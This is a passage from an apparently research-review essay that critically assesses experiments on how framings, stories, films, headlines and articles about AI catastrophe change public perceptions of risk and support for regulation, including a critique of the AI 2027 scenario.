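The figures are average changes on five-point scales. Participants received their packets at random, so the other groups can serve as a rough control. Readers of the warnings ended up just over half a point lower on both social impact and safety testing than people who read about language models. Their score on loss of control fell by about 0.2 points less than that group's. If answers varied about as much in both groups, chance would produce a gap that large roughly 3% of the time. The packet may therefore have made people more worried about losing control of AI, even though the before-and-after comparison couldn't detect it.

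This comparison also has weaknesses. Hou and colleagues excluded 3% of the people who read the warnings but 16% of those who read about language models, so the groups may no longer be fully comparable. People who read several pages of warnings could also easily guess what the researchers expected. And we can't attribute the result to the nuclear analogy, which took up only a few sentences. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to give some readers the same packet without those sentences.

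The warnings may also have affected how people talk about AI. Readers described a conversation with a chatbot in more human-like language after reading the packet than before. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

### Echoes and amplifiers

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran the largest set of tests of metaphors for AI. It wanted to help people understand how AI can reproduce discrimination, rather than to change what they believe about catastrophic risk. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as an "echo" or an "amplifier" of society's biases. The research involved 8,255 people between 2022 and 2024, of whom 7,867 took part in survey experiments.

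In early interviews, researchers tried seven comparisons, including steroids, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game. The survey experiments then tested echoes, amplifiers, a shredder whose strips an algorithm tapes back together, and a mine from which companies extract data. Participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, while a control group went straight to the questions.

According to FrameWorks Institute's May 2026 methods supplement, the amplifier message reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4% compared with the control group. It also raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.6%, but this result was not significant by the usual standard. The echo message had no clear effect by itself. A version that also said powerful people have most of the control raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5%, but that increase may have come from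 the claim about power rather than the echo.

FrameWorks tested 32 messages in its survey experiments and published figures for only a few of them, so some of the apparent successes may be due to chance. The experiments also ended in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and people know much more about AI now.

None of this measured fear of catastrophe, but some participants in the interviews and focus groups said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. Researchers then showed them a definition of AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, without human-like awareness or consciousness. The definition seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about AI as a technology that people control. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it wants the public to pay attention to present harms instead of what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns".

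People who warn of catastrophe could conclude that some fears are fragile. If someone fears AI because they imagine it becoming conscious, a single sentence denying that it is conscious may calm them. That sentence doesn't answer the instrumental-goal argument, since a chess robot could resist being switched off without being aware of anything. But a listener who learned about the danger from a comparison with the human mind may never have heard that argument.

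The finding doesn't contradict Hou and colleagues' result, because they changed the verbs in articles about something else, while FrameWorks told people directly that AI has no consciousness. The FrameWorks evidence is also weaker, because it comes from conversations without a control group, and the participants may have been going along with what they had just read.

### Comparisons with films

Many people first picture dangerous AI through films such as *The Terminator*. Such films might make a warning more frightening or easier to dismiss as science fiction. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that tested the effect of film images on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some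 both claims and some neither. Separately, each person saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or menacing film AIs, or no pictures. The film pictures showed a Terminator robot, the logo of Skynet (the AI that controls it) and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film.

The outcome was support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, based on questions about developing, funding and banning it. The pictures alone made no clear difference. Nor did the warning alone, with average support of 2.41 among people who read it and 2.50 among people who read neither claim. But the warning and the pictures of film villains together lowered support to 2.22, the lowest average of any group. If the Terminator had made the warning seem silly, support should have been higher in that group than among other readers of the warning.

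This is limited evidence against dismissal. The combined effect of text and pictures was small, and Bingaman and colleagues didn't ask how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Someone can want less funding for AI because it unsettles them, without thinking extinction is any more likely.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether science fiction explains why so many Americans oppose autonomous weapons. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people and reported in Good Authority, a politics site, that calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't increase opposition to them. An earlier study by Carpenter had likewise found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons didn't change when the question used its official name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

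Young and Carpenter also asked people which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half of the sample answered this before the questions about the weapons, and the other half answered it afterwards. Reminding people of the films first had no clear effect overall. People who had seen many of them were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been reminded of the films. However, people were not assigned to watch science fiction, so fans may differ from others in ways unrelated to films. Any effect of the reminder was also limited to a small group.

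In both experiments, film references did little on their own, and neither experiment found that they made the public as a whole less concerned. Interviews suggest that they may weaken a warning in a subtler way. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none in technical subjects. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted. Six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most thought that the films exaggerated a real problem, and typically placed any such future 100 to 200 years away.

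Those students hadn't dismissed the danger completely, but they thought it would come long after their own deaths. Many people raised a similar "not yet" objection to the 2023 extinction statement. A few students said that the films' relentless gloom had made them more positive about AI. If they described their own reactions accurately, the films backfired. Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss real concerns because those concerns resemble film plots. Their interviews can't show how often this happens, and few of the Americans who disagreed with the extinction statement gave science fiction as their reason.

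## Scenarios and stories: named victims and imagined futures

A scenario delivers its warning through a story, whereas the film experiments showed pictures of robots alongside a warning about AI. Readers of a scenario can therefore become alarmed without accepting a general claim about goals or deciding whether AI resembles a bomb. Wilson's scenario ranked first in a pilot, but the pilot was too small to rank the texts reliably. Larger experiments have tested stories about harms less severe than extinction.

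### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports one of these experiments, which Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. The stories covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each came in two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Ward's team had ChatGPT write first drafts, then edited them for consistency. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read one story and reported their concern about AI risks before and after.

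Concern rose whichever version people read. But everyone read about some harm from AI, so the difference between the two versions is stronger evidence than the overall rise. Reading about an individual victim raised concern by 0.06 points more than reading statistics did (b = −0.06, p = .016). The coefficient is negative because the team coded the statistical version as the higher number.

That is a small difference, at most about 0.11 standard deviations given a p-value of .016 and about 900 readers per version. At that size, a random reader of the victim's story would have about a 53% chance of being more concerned than a random reader of the statistics. Earlier research found a similar "identifiable victim effect", people's tendency to respond more strongly to one person in need than to a crowd. Lee and Feeley pooled 22 experiments in 2016 and found an average effect of about 0.1 standard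 deviations, with almost none in the largest studies.

Participants rated the victims' stories as more vivid, and a mediation analysis suggests that this explains the gap. Such an analysis divides a difference into the part that runs through some other measure and the part left over. Of the 0.06 points, 0.04 ran through vividness, almost nothing ran through how controllable the risk seemed, and 0.02 was left over. Ward and colleagues conclude that vividness accounts for the whole effect, because the leftover part was not significant (p = .422). With a gap this small, however, a third of it could be real and still escape detection. A reader whom a story frightened may also have called it vivid for that reason. (A figure caption in the write-up has the ratings the other way round, which contradicts the text and is presumably a slip.)

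Most of the stories drew on news reports of real harms. The exception, a hypothetical story about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the most compelling. That is mildly encouraging for people who warn about extinction, since it suggests that readers can find a story compelling without a real victim. But the story was about a chemical weapon, and none of the four subjects was an AI that escapes human control.

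Ward and colleagues also suggest that campaigners drop a well-known puzzle about asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, and say instead that AI systems could earn money, rent more computers and grow into a "population" of billions. The second example is easier to picture, but it doesn't include a victim. The experiment didn't test this advice, since no participant read either example.

### Why detail persuades

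A danger is psychologically distant if it seems remote in time or space, likely to affect only other people, or improbable. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, note that people tend to think about distant events abstractly and close ones concretely. For many people, an AI catastrophe is distant in several of these ways. A story set next spring on a familiar street makes it seem closer. Readers following a character may also argue less with the message than they would with a list of premises.

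Stories can also change how common a danger seems. *From catastrophic to concrete* points to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just read about a man arrested because of a facial recognition error will easily recall that case when a pollster asks how often such errors happen. The habit works well enough when people remember examples because they have come across many, but it misleads them when their only example is one a campaigner chose.

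### Why detail makes a story less likely

Each detail in a scenario is one more thing that has to happen. Suppose a story needs six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26%

If each of a story's six steps has a 50% chance, the chance of all six happening is 0.5⁶, or under 2%. A reader can therefore find every step likely and the whole story convincing, even though by their own estimates it probably won't happen.

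The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the underlying mistake the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. They described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, and asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Some critics think people took "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, but that can't easily explain another of the paper's results. One group gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a deadly flood than another group gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake made the flood easier to imagine by giving it a cause, but it also made the event less probable, because floods with other causes no longer counted.

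A scenario can also lead people to underestimate a danger, because someone who notices that the story is improbable may conclude that the danger itself is improbable. A householder can reasonably doubt that a burglar will climb through the kitchen window next Tuesday and still have good reason to lock the doors.

### The story of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known long scenario about AI, appeared as a website in April 2025. It begins with unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 and moves forward in dated instalments. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly capable systems that take over more and more of its research. The story then splits into two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In the race ending, data centres and laboratories cover the Earth by 2035. Humans are gone, replaced by creatures bred to resemble them, which sit in offices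 and happily approve of whatever the AI does.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and three colleagues worked out the predictions, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote them to be more engaging. They ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They say they aimed to predict accurately rather than to urge action, and that they depict only one of many possible futures.

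The scenario reached far more people than most writing about AI risk. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks, according to *AI 2027*, a follow-up post by AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the scenario. *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news article from tportal, reports that Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario and that it worried him. A video about it by 80,000 Hours has more than ten million views.

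### Multiplying the steps

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, praised the aim of stirring people to act but called the result a work of fiction, carried by thriller technique instead of forecasting. He compared its appeal to the Linda problem and then did the multiplication. If the story depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is

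0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004, or about 1 in 26 billion.

Marcus concluded that an asteroid was vastly more likely to hit him.

The answer depends almost entirely on the 5% per step, which Marcus called generous but did not derive from anything. At 50% per step, the chance of all eight is 0.4%. At 80% it is 17%, and at 95% it is 66%. Marcus also treated the steps as independent for simplicity, which lowers the result. An AI that is excellent at AI research would make an even better AI more likely. If a first step has a 5% chance and a second nearly always follows it, the chance of both is close to 5%, but multiplying 5% by 5% gives 0.25%.

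Even a correct multiplication would give only the chance of this particular story. Any equally detailed account of the next ten years, including a happy one, would also be very improbable. If there were 50 mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 0.4% chance, the chance of a catastrophe by one of them would be 20%.

This reply works only if the other routes exist and don't all depend on the same doubtful step. If every route needs an AI far more capable than people, and someone puts the chance of such an AI at 1%, adding routes can't raise the total above 1%. Marcus complained that Kokotajlo and colleagues gave no estimates for alternative scenarios. A reader would need something like those estimates to work out a P(doom) from the story.

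### The date in the title

The writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their median forecasts were later, as a note they added to the website in November 2025 explains. Many readers thought the writers expected it in 2027. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, the institute that Soares leads, describes the method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. This tends to produce a story in which events move faster than its writers expect.

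The reason is that most delays are individually unlikely. AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story made of the most plausible steps would include none of them. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so the story will probably leave out a delay that occurs.

Giving a scenario a date also makes it easier to dismiss when the date moves. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's team moved its forecasts later, to the early 2030s for AI that programs autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence. The Romanian outlet Antena 3 reported the change under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (roughly, "The end comes later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). A reader could easily conclude that the danger had passed, although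 a delay of a few years doesn't make a catastrophe much less likely. By April, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved their forecasts earlier by about a year and a half.

Dated predictions can also win over doubters. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most descriptive predictions were on pace. *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track in April 2026. That month, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reported that forecasters who had worked on the project's timelines and originally found the story farfetched had changed their minds. They cited a confrontation between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and a new Anthropic model that had gained powerful hacking abilities as a by-product of general improvements, much as an AI does in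 the story. They moved their forecast for superhuman programming from 2032 to 2031.

That is a modest shift, and it came from events rather than from reading the scenario. The early steps of a story can also come true without making its ending likely, because each later step might still not happen.

### Does exponential growth make it feel unreal?

*From catastrophic to concrete* argues that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a story about accelerating AI feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. For that reason, a scenario like *AI 2027* might not persuade the public.

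The mistake can be large. FutureSearch reports that the length of task AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, was doubling about every four months. Starting from one hour, six doublings in two years would bring it to 64 hours. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected one more hour every four months would predict seven hours, and would think an accurate forecast was about nine times too high.

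The explanation is plausible but untested. The paper relies on general research about growth and doesn't report asking anyone why *AI 2027* seemed unrealistic. Some readers may understand exponential growth but doubt that it will continue. Marcus made that objection, accusing the writers of assuming that every apparent exponential goes on indefinitely. Explaining compound growth would help readers who underestimate it, but it wouldn't address Marcus's objection.

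### Ten million views and no measure of belief

Nobody appears to have measured how *AI 2027* affects its readers' perceived risk. Website visits show that people were curious. There is more data on the 80,000 Hours video, but it doesn't answer the question either. About 97% of the people who rated the video gave it a thumbs up, though people who rate a video are seldom typical of those who watch it. The average viewer watched less than a third of it. Its makers have said they lack good data on who watches or whether watching changes what people do.

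80,000 Hours chose the story partly because it thought a story would work on people who didn't yet trust the organization. *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, which announced the channel, suggests that a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on viewers' existing trust. One reader replied that the opposite seemed true, because a specific set of predictions requires more trust than an abstract model that states its assumptions. Both could be right, since a stranger who would leave a lecture after two minutes may watch a story for half an hour and still have no reason to believe it.

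The scenario's writers don't expect even frightening events to put AI at the top of the public's concerns. In their story, AI systems have become expert hackers by 2027, yet they predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI that year when the polling firm Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. They pointed out that climate change, which worries many people, had recently got 1%.

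### Writing oneself into the story

Few people can picture themselves in OpenBrain's offices, but a story can also be about the reader's own life. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested such stories with the As-If Machine, a website that asks people about their circumstances, writes the opening of a story about them, and offers short continuations as they write the rest. Their two preregistered experiments covered cuts to American science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack against satellites (894 people).

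Participants in the first experiment wrote for about six minutes about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. Those in the second wrote about a day on which satellites failed. The researchers compared them with two other randomly assigned groups. One read a vignette, a short ready-made story on the same subject, and the other used the As-If Machine to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the personal story moved people than each alternative did.

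| Subject | Compared with | Psychological closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Vignette | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Vignette | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments. The way the researchers measured it makes the gain less surprising. They asked, for example, whether people could clearly imagine how the issue might affect them, and these participants had just spent several minutes doing so. The satellite vignette makes a fairer comparison than the science vignette because it described the everyday effects of an attack, while the science vignette was about a girl whom a new therapy had cured of cancer.

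Attitudes moved much more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In the science funding experiment, the personal story shifted attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the vignette among people who knew little about the subject, and by almost nothing among the rest. In the Harvard audience, too, newcomers to the arguments about AI moved furthest. AI is now constantly in the news, so opinions about it may be more like those about science funding than those about satellites, though opinions about extinction may be less settled.

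Neither experiment was about AI risk, and neither measured how likely people thought the imagined event was. A person could picture a satellite failure clearly and feel close to it while still putting its chance at 1%. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the method could make an invented risk feel just as personal as a real one. Participants also answered the questions immediately after writing, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts.

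Participants' comments show that details can both help and hurt. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in what people said had worked and in what they said had not. Some said it made the cuts real to them, while others thought no cancer patient would wait that long. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, at 37% of the substantive criticisms, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes moved more in this experiment, so some readers' disbelief evidently didn't cancel the story's effect on the group.

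Others focused so much on their own situation that they overlooked the policy. About 13% of the criticisms in the science experiment were of this kind, including one from a participant who thought more about science funding in their own life than about funding in general. In the satellite experiment, about 17% of the criticisms were that the story described the disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how better security could have prevented it.

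## Warnings of extinction in the press: headlines, fear and hope

Many people come across warnings about AI in the news, where they may read only the headline. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested such headlines on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made people more likely to say that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people less concerned about the harm AI does today, although critics had long argued that such warnings would.

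### The distraction objection

Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender make the critics' case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They point to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care, and accuse AI companies of directing regulators' attention to imaginary dangers instead. The journal *Nature* made a similar argument in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, quotes the editorial at length.

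Critics raised the objection again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI already causes harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. Ball (2026) made the same complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

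*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

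Almost all of this is about companies and politicians. Hoes and Gilardi tested a simpler version of the objection, that ordinary people who have just read about extinction will care less about biased hiring software.

### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in February, May and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited participants through Prolific, balancing the samples by gender and political ideology. Some participants saw five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about present dangers or five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten all the texts from real news items, using the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

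Participants then rated possible outcomes on up to three questions: whether AI would cause them or be capable of it, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much higher or lower readers of extinction headlines scored than the control group.

| Question | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause a catastrophe? | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
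| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Could AI cause present harms? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are present harms? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How significant is their impact? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough to produce three or four false positives by chance. Several results that would have been significant if tested alone are not significant after the adjustment.

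The rise in the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe remains after the adjustment in both experiments that used the five-point scale. If answers on that scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, a rise of 0.25 points would be about 0.2 standard deviations. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about half as large relative to the length of the scale and may be due to chance.

The question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, so a higher rating isn't quite a rise in perceived risk. Someone who believes that AI could design a deadly virus, but that governments will prevent it, might give a high rating. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first experiment that the question combined different things, so they added the questions about likelihood and impact. But they spell out the effects on those two questions only for present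 harms, so we can't tell from them how far the headlines would move a reader's P(doom).

If extinction headlines distracted readers from present harms, the effects on ratings of those harms would be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. This could be a contrast effect, since a biased algorithm may seem minor next to human extinction. But the result did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and participants rated every present harm instead of one chosen at random. Based on the June p-values, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point questions is unlikely. This is fairly good evidence that the headlines did not noticeably distract readers.

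Participants also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes this as being "much more worried" about present risks, but rating a harm as more likely doesn't mean worrying about it more. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the present harms are already happening, so anyone should rate them as more likely. Participants rated the impact of catastrophe and present harms about the same. Taken literally, that would make human extinction no more significant than misinformation or job losses. Perhaps many answers were near the top of the scale, or people who thought extinction far-fetched rated it lower on every question.

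The control group read nothing, which is a weakness because part of the effect could come from spending a minute thinking about AI, regardless of the content of the headlines. Comparing the extinction group with the people who read about AI's benefits would remove that part, but the headlines about benefits could move opinion in the other direction.

A reader of the LessWrong post noticed that the paper draws a conclusion only about how warnings of extinction affect concern about present harms. Even if those warnings don't reduce that concern, talk of present harms may still reduce concern about extinction. Researchers could check this using the responses of the group that saw headlines about present dangers.

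### Lawmakers, funders and editors

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence about individual readers. It leaves open what effect extinction warnings have on funding, regulation and the political agenda, since a committee can drop a bill even when survey respondents remain as worried as before. Some politicians share the critics' fear that these warnings draw attention away from more immediate problems. The UK House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from such problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

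Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that warnings of extinction distract from AI's current problems and found few. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Public interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches, grew or held steady as talk of extinction spread. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than the warnings.

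These examples show that politicians can attend to both kinds of harm but, without a control group of governments, they can't show what the same politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The paper acknowledges that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased or toxic material from training data may do little to prevent an AI from escaping human control.

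The LessWrong post quotes a prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, admitting he was wrong to worry that warnings of extinction would distract from AI's present harms. He separates the effect on individuals' opinions from campaigners' influence on policy, and thinks events have not borne out the worry about either. In his view, campaigners who focus on extinction and those who focus on present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have been unwilling to work together.

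Newspapers don't seem to have neglected present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks in AI coverage from 27 countries into six categories. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related ones.

That balance may have shifted since. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic passed 100 million views within days, whereas a nearly identical post by Jan Leike of OpenAI had 6.1 million in 2024. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's warning spread partly because many Americans had since turned against data centres, over electricity prices among other things. If so, a present grievance helped a warning of extinction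 instead of competing with it. This is one journalist's reading of one episode, and Lichtenberg also notes that posts can go viral for nearly arbitrary reasons. But people who see extinction headlines now have probably already seen many more than Hoes and Gilardi's participants had in early 2024, so five more might affect them less.

### A frightening article and a hopeful one

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student who posts as Johanna on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article about AI risk with a different tone. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article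 moved from fear to hope.

The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Each group had about 300 people. The existential risk from AI was rated "extremely high", the top of a scale from 1 to 7, by 9% of the people who read the fear article (roughly 27 people) and 2% of the control group (roughly 6). The fear article's readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low". Chance would very rarely produce a difference as large as the rise from 2% to 9%, though the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 percentage points.

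Support for policy followed a different pattern. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were not significant. Johanna's analysis suggests that the hope article raised support as much as the fear article partly because its readers thought regulation would work better. Even people who are very frightened of AI may see no point in a regulator they expect to fail.

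The articles may have differed in how well they raised support, even though the difference wasn't significant. A study with groups of 300 would usually miss a gap smaller than about 0.23 standard deviations, and many effects in this field are smaller than that.

The fear article increased support for a more drastic proposal, a six-month pause in some AI development, more than the other articles did. Support for the pause was higher among people who felt fearful and lower among those who felt hopeful. Readers of the fear and hope articles also said they were more likely than the control group to look for information about AI risks or talk about them in the next six months, but these effects were fairly small.

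### When fear costs credibility

Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, and Johanna concludes that this reduced its effect. A frightening article can make the danger seem greater by scaring people, but it can also make some of them suspect exaggeration and discount what they read, so the measured effect is the sum of the two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fear article adds 1.2 points to perceived risk by scaring people and loses 0.4 points because they find it hard to believe:

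1.2 − 0.4 = +0.8

If a milder article scares people less, adding 0.5 points, and loses nothing to disbelief, the fear article still adds 0.3 points more. Fear alone would have given it a lead of 0.7 points, but disbelief reduced that lead without eliminating it. Readers of the fear article ended up seeing more risk than the control group, so it did not backfire. Some of them may have dismissed it, but others were alarmed enough to raise the average.

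Johanna measured fear and credibility but did not assign them at random, so the data don't show that campaigners would do best with a warning that is equally frightening but easier to believe. A person who was already sure that AI is harmless would probably find the article unconvincing and rate the risk as low, so low credibility and low perceived risk would go together even if neither caused the other. An experimenter could test whether credibility affects perceived risk by giving everyone the same frightening article, with good sources for its claims in half of the copies and none in the rest.

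Using one article per tone is also a serious limitation. Johanna wrote all three to keep them comparable, but they inevitably differed in more than tone. For example, the hope article described ways to reduce the risk, which gave readers policy information that the fear article left out. This information, rather than the hopeful feeling, may have led readers to support regulation. Johanna acknowledged such differences when a commenter raised them, and she had asked readers about their emotions partly for this reason.

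Recruiting more people would not solve this problem. With 100,000 readers, Johanna could have measured the effect of these articles almost exactly and still not known whether another frightening article would have the same effect. Finding out would take many articles of each kind, ideally by different writers. Johanna also acknowledges other weaknesses, including too many tests without firm hypotheses.

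### Real articles and videos

Before either of these studies, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, tested warnings that news outlets and YouTubers had published. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the results of the study, by Alexia Georgiadis, which used seven articles and three videos. These included a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's fears, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and pieces from Vox and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. For each item, 50 American or Dutch adults recruited through Prolific answered the same questions before and after reading or watching it.

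The Observatory's participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after reading or watching a warning. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about five times the 1.3-point rise that Grace and Young found with their short arguments. Whole articles and videos may persuade better than a few lines of text. But the two studies asked different questions, and the Observatory had no control group. Its participants also answered the same question twice, so many must have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

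Participants also ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction. Georgiadis counted their awareness as increased if they ranked AI higher the second time or named it for the first time. By that measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. This test is generous, because a person who has just watched a video about AI can remember it and name AI without believing what it said.

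The measure also can't detect a backfire, because anyone who ranked AI lower afterwards went into the same category as people who hadn't changed their minds. Commenting on the summary, Vasco Grilo proposed using the average change in people's estimates instead, since that reflects falls and the size of each change. Otto replied that the full paper also covers average changes.

The gap between 26% and 64% is probably not due to chance alone. If all ten items had been equally effective, the best and worst groups of 50 would still typically differ by about 21 percentage points, and the actual gap was 38. But each item had its own survey, and three of the ten were in Dutch, so differences between the respondents may explain part of the gap. Videos raised extinction estimates by nearly 5 points more than articles did, but there were only three videos, so one unusually effective video could account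 for much of that difference.

Another commenter, Peter Wildeford, warned against generalising from Prolific without adjusting the sample to match the population. He wrote that its users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi partly addressed this problem by balancing the samples in their experiments for ideology. A political lean matters less when researchers compare randomly assigned groups, because it affects all the groups equally, but it still matters if liberals and conservatives respond differently to warnings.

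In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and concluded that outlets people trust are more persuasive. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 1.5 points after items from The Economist and CNN but by only 0.7 to 0.9 after items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. The extinction estimates fit this explanation badly, because the largest rise (11 points) and one of the two smallest (about 4) both followed articles in *Time*. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed earlier for the AI Impacts poll, a gap that large between the highest and lowest of seven average rises would not be surprising even if all the items were equally persuasive.

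### An unknown ingredient

The CNN segment did especially well in the first round, and readers of Otto's summary disagreed about why. One credited Hawking's reputation as a scientist. Another, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results. Kraus also noted that most of the CNN segment was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, whom Kraus thought an excellent speaker. Either reader could be right, but the segment's pictures or arguments could also explain the result.

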